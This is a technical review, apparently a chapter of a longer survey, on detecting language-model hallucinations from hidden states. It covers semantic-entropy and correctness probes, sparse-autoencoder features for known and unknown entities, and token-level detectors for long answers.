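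The last step is to fit a logistic regression that predicts this label from the hidden state, in the same way as for a correctness probe. Once trained, the probe takes the hidden state from a single pass and returns the probability that the question has high semantic entropy. Training requires no reference answers.

Reducing entropy to two values discards detail, since 0.90 and 1.61 get the same label, but the exact labeling method seems to matter little. Splitting the questions into two equal halves worked almost as well, and an early attempt at graded labels brought no improvement.

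### Results on familiar and new questions

Kossen and colleagues used four question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ Open (questions people typed into Google). Llama 2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini gave short answers of about 15 characters. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B also answered in full sentences of about 100 characters. The researchers trained probes at the last token of the question and at the last token of the answer.

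The first experiment tested whether the probes could predict if semantic entropy was labeled high or low. On short answers, AUROC at the end of the answer was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. It was only slightly lower at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

For Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, the probe's AUROC was very high even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because BioASQ has many yes-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy. A probe can do well there by recognising the form of the question.

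Another experiment suggests that the probes detect more than question types. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and reduced average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the questions were the same and the probe had never been trained on inputs with passages.

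Neither semantic-entropy probes nor correctness probes were consistently better at predicting wrong answers on the question sets used for training. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.8 points in favour of semantic-entropy probes to 2.0 points in favour of correctness probes, depending on the model and answer length. Correctness probes were often ahead for Llama 2 7B and for Llama 3 70B's full-sentence answers, but their average lead was small.

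On question sets not used in training, semantic-entropy probes predicted errors better than correctness probes for every model. The gap was 10.5 points for Mistral 7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 for Llama 2 7B and 6.2 for Llama 3 70B. For Llama 2 70B, which gave both short and long answers, it was 7.9 points in one format and 2.2 in the other. Semantic entropy calculated from ten samples still predicted errors better than either probe.

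### Whether uncertainty is easier to read than truth

Kossen and colleagues suggest that probes trained to predict semantic entropy transfer better than probes trained to predict correctness because semantic entropy is a property of the model. A model's hidden states should reflect how much the meaning of its answer would vary across samples, but whether the answer is correct also depends on facts outside the model and on a grader who may be mistaken. In support, they report that probes predicted semantic entropy with a significantly higher AUROC than they predicted correctness.

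That comparison shows that entropy is easier to predict than correctness, but not that predicting it is more useful. On BioASQ, entropy was easy to predict partly because the dataset includes yes-no questions, and recognizing one is little help in judging whether the answer is right. The results on familiar questions also count against the argument. If correctness were much harder to read from hidden states, correctness probes should have done worse than entropy probes there too, but they mostly did not.

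The researchers' other explanation fits better. Correctness probes may rely more than semantic-entropy probes on cues specific to their training questions, such as their topic.

Whichever explanation is right, a semantic-entropy probe has the same main weakness as semantic entropy itself. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover errors a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. For example, a model might give the same right answer every time to 60 of 100 questions, the same wrong answer every time to 15, and varying wrong answers to the other 25. Semantic entropy would have an AUROC of 0.81 on these questions, counting ties as half. But a system that answered only the questions with zero entropy would get 15 of its 75 answers wrong, and no stricter threshold could reduce that 20% error rate, even with a probe that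 predicted semantic entropy perfectly.

Consistent errors are common enough to matter. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that many of Qwen3 4B's answers to trivia questions, both right and wrong, had zero semantic entropy. A correctness probe often gave the wrong ones a higher risk score. Over all the questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy. For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.884 against the probe's 0.813, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

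Semantic entropy does worse on questions chosen to elicit misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA. On that dataset, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes. The study sampled only five answers per question, at a temperature of 0.7, which probably put semantic entropy at some disadvantage. But more samples can't help when the model repeats the same misconception in every answer.

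### Estimating entropy from fewer samples

Since 2024, researchers have also reduced the compute needed to estimate semantic entropy. Better estimates give probes better training labels, but a probe now saves less compute compared with estimating semantic entropy directly.

Ten samples tend to give too low a value, because they miss some of the meanings the model could have produced. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, adapt a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once. If $f_1$ of the $n$ answers have a meaning that occurs only once, the estimated coverage of the sample is $C = 1 - f_1/n$, and the corrected entropy is

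$$\hat H = -\sum_k \frac{C p_k \ln (C p_k)}{1-(1-C p_k)^n}$$

The numerator shrinks each share to leave some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that share would appear at least once in $n$ samples, so dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight. In the Connecticut example, New Haven is the only meaning that occurs once, so $C$ is 0.9 and the estimate rises from 0.90 to about 1.06.

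McCabe and colleagues' estimator combines this coverage figure with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers entail one another. They compared ten-sample estimates with semantic entropy computed from 100 samples, across five models and four question sets. Their estimator had the lowest squared error in all 20 combinations. For Mistral 7B on BioASQ, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73.

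Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce the number of samples instead. They start with a belief about how the model's probability is spread over possible meanings and update it after each answer. They stop sampling once the entropy estimate is precise enough, so they draw fewer samples for questions with consistent answers than for those with scattered answers.

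Their method also uses the probability of each generated answer. If the model writes "Bridgeport" with a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together can have a probability of at most 0.05, so even one sample can show that the entropy is low. On average, the method needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC, or about six answers instead of ten. This reduction is useful, but the method still takes several times as much compute as a probe.

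*Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) proves that when an unreliable judge groups answers by meaning, the difficulty of estimating semantic entropy depends on how many meanings are rare. A question with two likely answers needs far fewer samples than one with many unlikely answers.

None of these corrections changes the result when the model makes the same error every time. If ten sampled answers all have the same meaning, no meaning occurs only once, so the coverage estimate is 1 and the corrected entropy is still 0.

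### Learning the whole distribution of answers

A semantic-entropy probe reduces the model's possible answers to one label. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict the whole distribution of answers. They sample 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions and convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The network learns to predict the distribution of these vectors from only the hidden state at the last token of the question. Once the network is trained, the spread of its predicted distribution serves as the risk score, so no answers need to be sampled. Training requires neither reference answers nor entailment judgments.

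This method predicted errors less accurately than a simple semantic-entropy probe. Averaged over seven models, its AUROC on trivia was 0.708, compared with 0.759 for the probe. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark the two were nearly the same, at 0.623 for this method and 0.628 for the probe.

The network can also score an answer by how well it fits the predicted distribution. For most models, this score distinguished the model's answer from a random answer to another question with an AUROC above 0.95. A wrong answer can also fit the distribution well, and the score was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.62.

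On trivia, the network's risk score outperformed the measured spread of the 32 sampled answers for four of the seven models, even though the network had learned from those answers. Phillips and colleagues attribute this partly to questions on which the model always gives the same answer. The measured spread is then zero, but the network can still assign some risk if the hidden state resembles those of questions with varied answers. A semantic-entropy probe could benefit in the same way, although its training labels don't distinguish a repeated error from a repeated correct answer.

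The network works better for some models than for others. For Qwen3 4B, some versions had predictions almost unrelated to the measured spread. Phillips and colleagues recommend checking this relationship on held-out questions before relying on the scores. The same check makes sense for semantic-entropy probes.

### Choosing between the two targets

For questions like those in the training set, newer results favour probes trained to predict correctness over those trained to predict semantic entropy. Phillips and colleagues compared both kinds of probe with full semantic entropy in two papers. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the question. The table gives average AUROCs for predicting errors. The seven-model rows come from the paper on self-distillation and the four-model rows from the paper on selective prediction.

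| Questions | Models | Full semantic entropy | Semantic-entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| MMLU | 7 | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |
| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 4 | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 4 | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

The correctness probe scored one to six points higher than the semantic-entropy probe in four of the five rows and tied with it on BioASQ. The four-model results are less certain because each test set had only about 150 questions. Full semantic entropy did best of the three except on MMLU, where many questions require reasoning and the correctness probe did slightly better with a small fraction of the compute.

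Neither paper trained the two probes on one question set and tested them on another, so the evidence that semantic-entropy probes transfer better still comes mainly from Kossen and colleagues, whose models date from 2023 and 2024. The self-distillation network provides some indirect support. When Phillips and colleagues trained it on trivia or MMLU and tested it on the other, its AUROC was only 0.04 to 0.05 lower than that of a network trained on the new questions, but they did not test a correctness probe in the same way.

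Developers who have many real queries but no reference answers have good reason to train a probe to predict semantic entropy. Labelling 2,000 queries takes 20,000 sampled answers and no human grading. They can also train the probe on the kind of query it will be used on, so it may not need to transfer to a new kind, whereas a correctness probe trained on public trivia would have to.

Correctness is usually a better target than semantic entropy when a builder has a few hundred graded answers from the right domain, which was enough for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction. The builder needs about that many anyway to measure how often the probe is wrong and choose a cut-off. It then takes little extra work to train a probe on each target and compare them, or to combine the two signals, as Phillips and colleagues do.

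Semantic entropy is a poor target when the model is likely to have learned the same wrong answer from many sources. If the maximum dose of a drug was lowered after the model's training data was collected, the model may give a nurse the old dose every time. The semantic entropy of its answers would be zero, and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy would tend to rate the question as safe to answer.

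## Features that mark an entity as known or unknown

We can't tell what a probe's direction represents from the labels used to train it. Another approach is to split hidden states into simpler parts without labels, then look for a part that is active when the model lacks the information it needs. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Do I Know This Entity?* to find features that depend on whether a model recognises the film, player, city or song in a prompt.

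### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that a hidden state is a sum of directions, each representing one property of the text, such as being about basketball. A model seems to represent far more properties than a hidden state has numbers, so each number contributes to many properties and means little alone. But only a few properties apply to any one token. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of directions and rewrites each hidden state $h$ as a weighted sum of a few of them:

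$$h \approx \hat h = \sum_j a_j\, d_j + b, \qquad a_j = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad z_j = e_j \cdot h + c_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and the activation $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. The network learns the weights $e_j$, the constants $c_j$ and $b$, and the threshold $\theta_j$. With a threshold of 0.5, a feature is off when $z_j$ is 0.4 and has an activation of 0.9 when $z_j$ is 0.9.

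Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0$$

The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations of 1.8 and 2.4, exactly reproduce a toy hidden state of (1.8, 2.4). The direction (0.6, 0.8) alone, with an activation of 3, also reproduces it exactly. The penalty is lower for the single direction. In real models, there are many more directions than numbers in the hidden state. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders that represent the 3,584 numbers of a Gemma 2 9B hidden state with 131,072 features, of which about 30 are active at a time.

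Researchers name a feature by looking at the text on which it is active, so a label like "unknown entity" is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. The features also depend partly on the training run. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features.

### Finding the entity features

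Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, together with attributes such as a player's birthplace or a song's album. They had Gemma 2 models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and checked the completions against the database. They classified an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

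The paper acknowledges that these labels are imperfect, because a model can guess some attributes. For example, it is easier to guess which country a city is in from its name than which album a song is on from its title.

For each entity, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the name in every layer. They then ran it through Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Each feature gets a separation score, which is the fraction of known entities on which it is active minus the fraction of unknown ones:

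$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

The score for unknown entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. A feature that is active on 80% of known films and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7 for films, but it might respond only to famous films. The researchers therefore calculated a score for each entity type $t$ and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest:

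$$\text{known-entity feature} = \arg\max_{j} \min_{t}\; s_{j}^{\text{known},\,t}$$

By this rule, a feature that scores 0.4 on all four types ranks above one that scores 0.7 on three types and 0.1 on songs. The search covered all layers and excluded features active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked at around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The features that worked across all four entity types were also concentrated in the middle layers, in both this model and Llama 3.1 8B. That makes sense, because the model has to combine "12", "Angry" and "Men" into a title before it can recognize the film.

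The tokens in familiar names are easier to predict, so the known-entity and unknown-entity features might reflect only how probable the tokens are. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found negligible correlations between the features' activations and token probabilities, although tokens that activated the unknown-entity feature tended to be less probable.

They also tested 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of them and the known-entity feature on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13%. A detector that relied on the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B would have missed nearly half of these songs, though some titles may match older songs or phrases. Che and Li tested both Gemma features on 800 held-out entities. The known-entity feature separated known from unknown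 entities with an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.745 for the unknown-entity feature.

### Steering the model with the features

A feature can track familiarity without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d_j$$

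They did this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes refuses to answer a question, responding that it has no access to the information. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, which had not been fine-tuned to refuse. If their features still affect refusals in the chat model, fine-tuning probably used a mechanism that already existed in the base model.

The unmodified model refused to answer some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message raised refusals to nearly 100%. It also made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Random features added at the same layer and strength did not have this effect. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example led the model to make up facts about a non-existent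 player, Wilson Brown.

The researchers also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights. For every matrix $W$ whose output goes into the hidden state, they subtracted the part that points along the direction $d$, which has length 1:

$$W \leftarrow W - W d^{\top} d$$

After this change, no layer can write along $d$. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model needs $d$ to refuse.

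Part of the effect may come through attention, the mechanism that copies information from one token's hidden state to another's. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads copy attributes from the last token of a name to the place where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads copies "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. The heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the known-entity feature increased their attention to the name, and adding the unknown-entity feature reduced it, even when the entity was known.

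The effects on refusals were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama, adding the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals at all. Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's effect on attention with the effects of ten random features. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the random features.

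### Testing the features at natural strengths

The steering in these experiments added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. A change that large can affect later computations that ordinary variation in the feature never affects. Che and Li therefore tested the same two features in Gemma 2 2B at strengths that occur on ordinary questions.

They first reproduced the steering result. On 400 questions about unknown entities, refusals rose from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points (interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the extreme value that steering produces raised them by 12 points. Much of the original effect therefore seems to depend on steering the later tokens as well.

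In another test, Che and Li paired 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones. The model refused 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown question into its known partner reproduced 12% of that gap, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Copying from the known question into the unknown one removed 7% of the gap for the unknown-entity feature and 20% for the known-entity feature. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

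Another experiment measured accuracy on questions about things with both a common and a rare name. For example, the model answered questions about the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* under that name and under "BFP4F". Over 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state at the name from the common-name question into the rare-name one recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The hidden state therefore contains information that helps the model answer, but very little of it is in this feature.

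Testing a feature at a single token can understate its role, because the same information may be present at other tokens and layers. Che and Li show this with a different direction, which controls whether a model refuses instructions. Removing it at one token lowered refusals by about 5 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. This may explain why Ferrando and colleagues saw such a large effect when they removed the unknown-entity direction from all the weights.

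A detector can still use a feature that predicts errors, even if the feature has little influence on the model. But these results are a reason not to treat the feature as a switch that controls whether the model answers. They also make it less safe to assume that the feature and the model's refusals will stay correlated on new kinds of questions.

### The default refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

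In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied features of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model. They approximated parts of the model with 30 million sparse features and traced which features raised or lowered others on a given prompt. They then changed those features in the real model to test whether its behaviour changed as predicted.

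One example uses an invented name, Michael Batkin. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the model, in its role as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it responded with an apology and wrote that it could find no record of him.

The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. They are active by default because features present in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate them. The tokens of an ordinary name also activate "unfamiliar name" features, which increase their activation further. With Michael Batkin, nothing counteracts this, so the model declines to answer.

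Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unfamiliar name" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The test results mostly fit this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan. As in Gemma, the changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the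 prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

The circuit can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model declined. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan example were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such cases as misfires in which the familiar name turns off the default refusal and the model then produces a plausible answer.

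Lindsey and colleagues write that the mechanism distinguishes familiar entities from unfamiliar ones, but that it is unclear whether it also reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows. The model may only be guessing what it is likely to know from the entities in the question, and the Karpathy example supports that reading.

### Recognising a subject and knowing a fact about it

A model can recognise a subject without knowing the fact asked for, as with the town of Tiztoutine, and the definition of a known entity allows for this. Wikidata supplied up to six attributes for each film: director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast. A model that gets only the director and genre right still counts as knowing the film. If the known-entity feature works as intended, it is active for all six questions, including the four the model gets wrong.

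In the sentences used to find the features, a feature's activation at the entity's name cannot depend on which fact is requested, because the name comes first. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the hidden state at "Men" depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the feature's activation is the same whether the sentence goes on to the director or the running time. A probe at the end of the question doesn't have this limitation, because the hidden state there can also reflect the requested fact.

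An active unknown-entity feature is therefore more useful than an active known-entity feature. If a model doesn't recognise a drug's name, any dose it gives is suspect, and the nurse's software has good reason to pass the question to a pharmacist. A model that recognises the name may still give the wrong dose, so recognition alone is a poor reason to skip the pharmacist's check.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked directly for a feature that separates right from wrong answers. They excluded refusals and recorded the hidden state at a marker that opens the model's turn, just before the answer. For each feature, they divided the difference between its average activation on correct and wrong answers by the standard error of that difference. They again ranked features by their weakest result across entity types and kept the top one.

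In an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, the best such feature had an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out questions. In ordinary text, it is active on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation", so it may represent something like "this is not known" and not just the subject of the question.

An AUROC of 0.73 is good for a single interpretable feature, but it leaves many errors undetected. The figure covers only films, cities and songs, because the model refused nearly all the questions about players. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction averaged 0.78, although on different models and questions.

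### Familiarity in Polish

Ferrando and colleagues worked in English. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models' familiarity with 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and with 240 invented names. The models came from two families adapted to Polish, Bielik and PLLuM, and two multilingual families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Brzezinka used a linear probe instead of sparse features, training it at the last token of the question to tell well-known entities from invented ones.

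On held-out entities, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 in the largest model of each family. Some of this separation may come from the names' spelling, because a classifier that used only spelling reached 0.79.

In an earlier set of entities, Brzezinka changed only the language of the question, from Polish ("Kim jest") to English ("Who is"). Probes trained in one language and tested in the other on the same entities kept at least 96% of their AUROC in six Bielik and Gemma models. On new entities, they kept 98% to 100% in the Bielik models but only 74% to 93% in the Gemma models. Even the test on new entities is a fairly easy test of transfer, since the name is the largest part of the question and was not translated.

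Familiarity predicted wrong answers much less consistently. The probe's AUROC was 0.76 for Bielik, 0.72 for PLLuM and 0.91 for Qwen3, but the Qwen3 figure is very uncertain because the model was mostly right about only seven of the 240 real entities in the test. For Gemma 4 12B, the AUROC was only 0.41, because the judge usually counted refusals as correct and Gemma refused mostly on unfamiliar entities. When Gemma did answer, it was right too rarely to calculate a meaningful figure for those questions alone. Semantic entropy from five samples was steadier, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81 across the four models.

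Only Gemma refused any questions, declining 52% to 64% of those about real people but just 3% of those about cities. The other three models never refused in 1,600 answers each, even though their hidden states also differed between real and invented names. For these models, a developer could use a probe to detect unfamiliar names and send them to a search system before the model answers.

Brzezinka steered Gemma along a familiarity direction. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, and pushing the other way cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero.

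Random directions of the same length garbled the text and never produced a refusal. Like the earlier steering experiments, this shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that it normally does.

### When the model declines although it knows

Features for "I don't know" can also be active when the model has the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was told that it was a preschool student. When asked for the square root of 27, it replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered 3√3 when it was told that it was a graduate student or was given no role.

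Giving the model the role of a child increased the activation of the "I don't know" features. Another feature, for hard problems, added to the effect. That feature was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered as a "preschool student". Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result, based on tracing a single prompt, but it suggests that these features partly reflect what the character would say. Many deployed models are given a role in their instructions. In such a system, a detector that reads "I don't know" features could flag answers that the model would otherwise get right, so developers should test it with the instructions the model will have in use.

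### Detectors built on sparse features

A detector doesn't have to rely on a single feature. HalluSAE, the system that Chen and colleagues built for Gemma 2 9B, combines 100. They are not known- or unknown-entity features. The researchers chose them for how much they push the model towards a wrong answer and away from the right one:

$$C_j = a_j\, d_j \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

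$u_{\text{wrong}}$ and $u_{\text{correct}}$ are the vectors the model uses at its final step to score the wrong and correct tokens. If a feature adds 2.0 to the score of "1993" and 0.5 to the score of the correct year, its $C_j$ is 1.5. Choosing the features requires known answers, but the detector can then run without them.

Chen and colleagues looked for these features in layers 23 to 35, where the sparse features of right and wrong answers increasingly diverged. They trained a logistic regression on the 100 features with the largest values. Some have a recognisable pattern. One is associated with answering 1993 regardless of the correct year, and another with mixing up pairs such as Tesla and Edison.

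They trained the detector on 1,440 examples from HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, and tested it on 360 others and on 4,000 trivia examples. The table gives the AUROC for HalluSAE and three of its eight baselines. HaloScope is a detector that uses ordinary hidden states.

| Detector | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope | 0.844 | 0.789 |
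| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.628 | 0.719 |

The lead over HaloScope is large on the kind of data used for training but only 1.5 points on trivia. The paper also reports two trivia accuracies, 76.2% and 78.3%, for what appears to be the same setup, so a 1.5-point lead is weak evidence of an advantage.

The choice of features clearly matters, since 100 random features from the same layers reached only 0.76 on HaluEval and 0.68 on trivia. Whether the features need to be sparse is less clear. None of the eight baselines is a linear probe on the ordinary hidden states of layers 23 to 35, so some of HalluSAE's advantage could come from the layers it uses. Chen and colleagues also tested only one model, and a developer would need sparse autoencoders for any other model before using the method on it.

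## Long answers, reasoning and code

The probes described so far give one score to a question or a short answer. People also ask models for treatment plans, legal summaries and computer programs, where right and wrong claims appear together. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) includes a plan that Llama 3.3 70B wrote for a woman with mania three days after giving birth. The plan sensibly advises monitoring her blood levels, but its lithium dose is too low for acute mania, and it overstates how safe lithium is during breastfeeding. One low score for the whole plan would not show a nurse which lines to check.

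Whole-answer labels are also poor training data. If an answer makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. Most long answers would therefore count as wrong, and a probe could predict the labels well by detecting length.

Researchers have instead scored individual tokens or reasoning steps. For tasks judged by their end result, such as programming, they have also tried to predict success before the model starts.

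### Scoring every token

Obeso and colleagues score tokens but label entities (names, places, dates, quantities and citations). An entity has a clear start and end in the text. Earlier fact-checking systems split an answer into claims and reworded them, which made it hard to trace an error to particular tokens.

The researchers had five open models write detailed answers to prompts about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated. They discarded any entity that did not exactly match text in the answer, because Claude occasionally reported on phrases that weren't there.

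The probe is linear and scores every token at a layer 95% of the way through the model. For Llama 3.3 70B this is layer 76 of 80, also the best layer for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction. A high score here marks a likely error, so AUROC is the chance that a hallucinated entity scores above a supported one.

Labelling every token in a wrong entity as wrong causes a problem. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year should be 2001, only the last digits are wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

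$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)\;+\;\omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\Big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\Big)$$

BCE is the penalty used in logistic regression, $p_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a hallucinated entity and 0 otherwise. The first sum runs over all tokens, with ten times the weight on those inside an entity. The second runs over entities and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

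Suppose the three tokens of a wrong date score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first sum adds penalties of 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, even though the 0.9 is enough to flag the error. The second sum uses only the highest score, so it adds 0.11. If the date were right, the second sum would add 2.30, because one high score would wrongly flag the whole entity. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the highest-scoring one.

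The researchers also trained a version with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices added to the model's layers. This version changes the model, so it isn't strictly a probe. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | With adapters |
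|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes had their largest lead on long answers. To calculate semantic entropy for these answers, the researchers cut the answer off just before each entity and sampled ten continuations. This probably worked poorly because different continuations can all be correct, as with questions that have many right answers.

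Asking the model whether a sentence contained a hallucination worked fairly well on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 for the two Llama models. On long answers, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68, and training the models for this task improved it only slightly.

Even the version with adapters caught only 72% of hallucinated entities on LongFact, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. In an answer with 30 correct entities and 10 wrong ones, it would flag about seven of the wrong ones and three of the correct ones. AUROC does not show these proportions. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses recall and precision (the share of flagged tokens that are really wrong).

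The method also has difficulty with false statements about real things, such as "Lithium is generally considered compatible with breastfeeding", which contains no invented name or date. Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase when it found such an error, but most labelled spans were short, with a median of five tokens.

Adapters can make the model itself worse. Without any constraint, they cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MMLU exam questions from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities prevented this drop, and the adapters still reached an AUROC of 0.890 on LongFact, compared with 0.854 for the linear probe.

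Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network trained on the same kind of labels. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they report that AUROC on LongFact rose from 0.902 to 0.953, but the share of errors caught at a 10% false-positive rate rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%. Their results table also gives identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, which are different quantities, so the size of the improvement is doubtful.

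A deployed detector also has to find the entities without an annotator. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains one probe to predict whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same entity and another to predict whether the entity is hallucinated.

### Transfer to short answers, mathematics and other models

Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B only on long answers and tested them on trivia. Their AUROC was less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on trivia. Trivia labels are much cheaper, but on long answers, probes trained on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had.

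The 0.98 on trivia is probably higher than a deployed system would achieve. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. This removed questions with mixed results, which are usually the hardest to classify.

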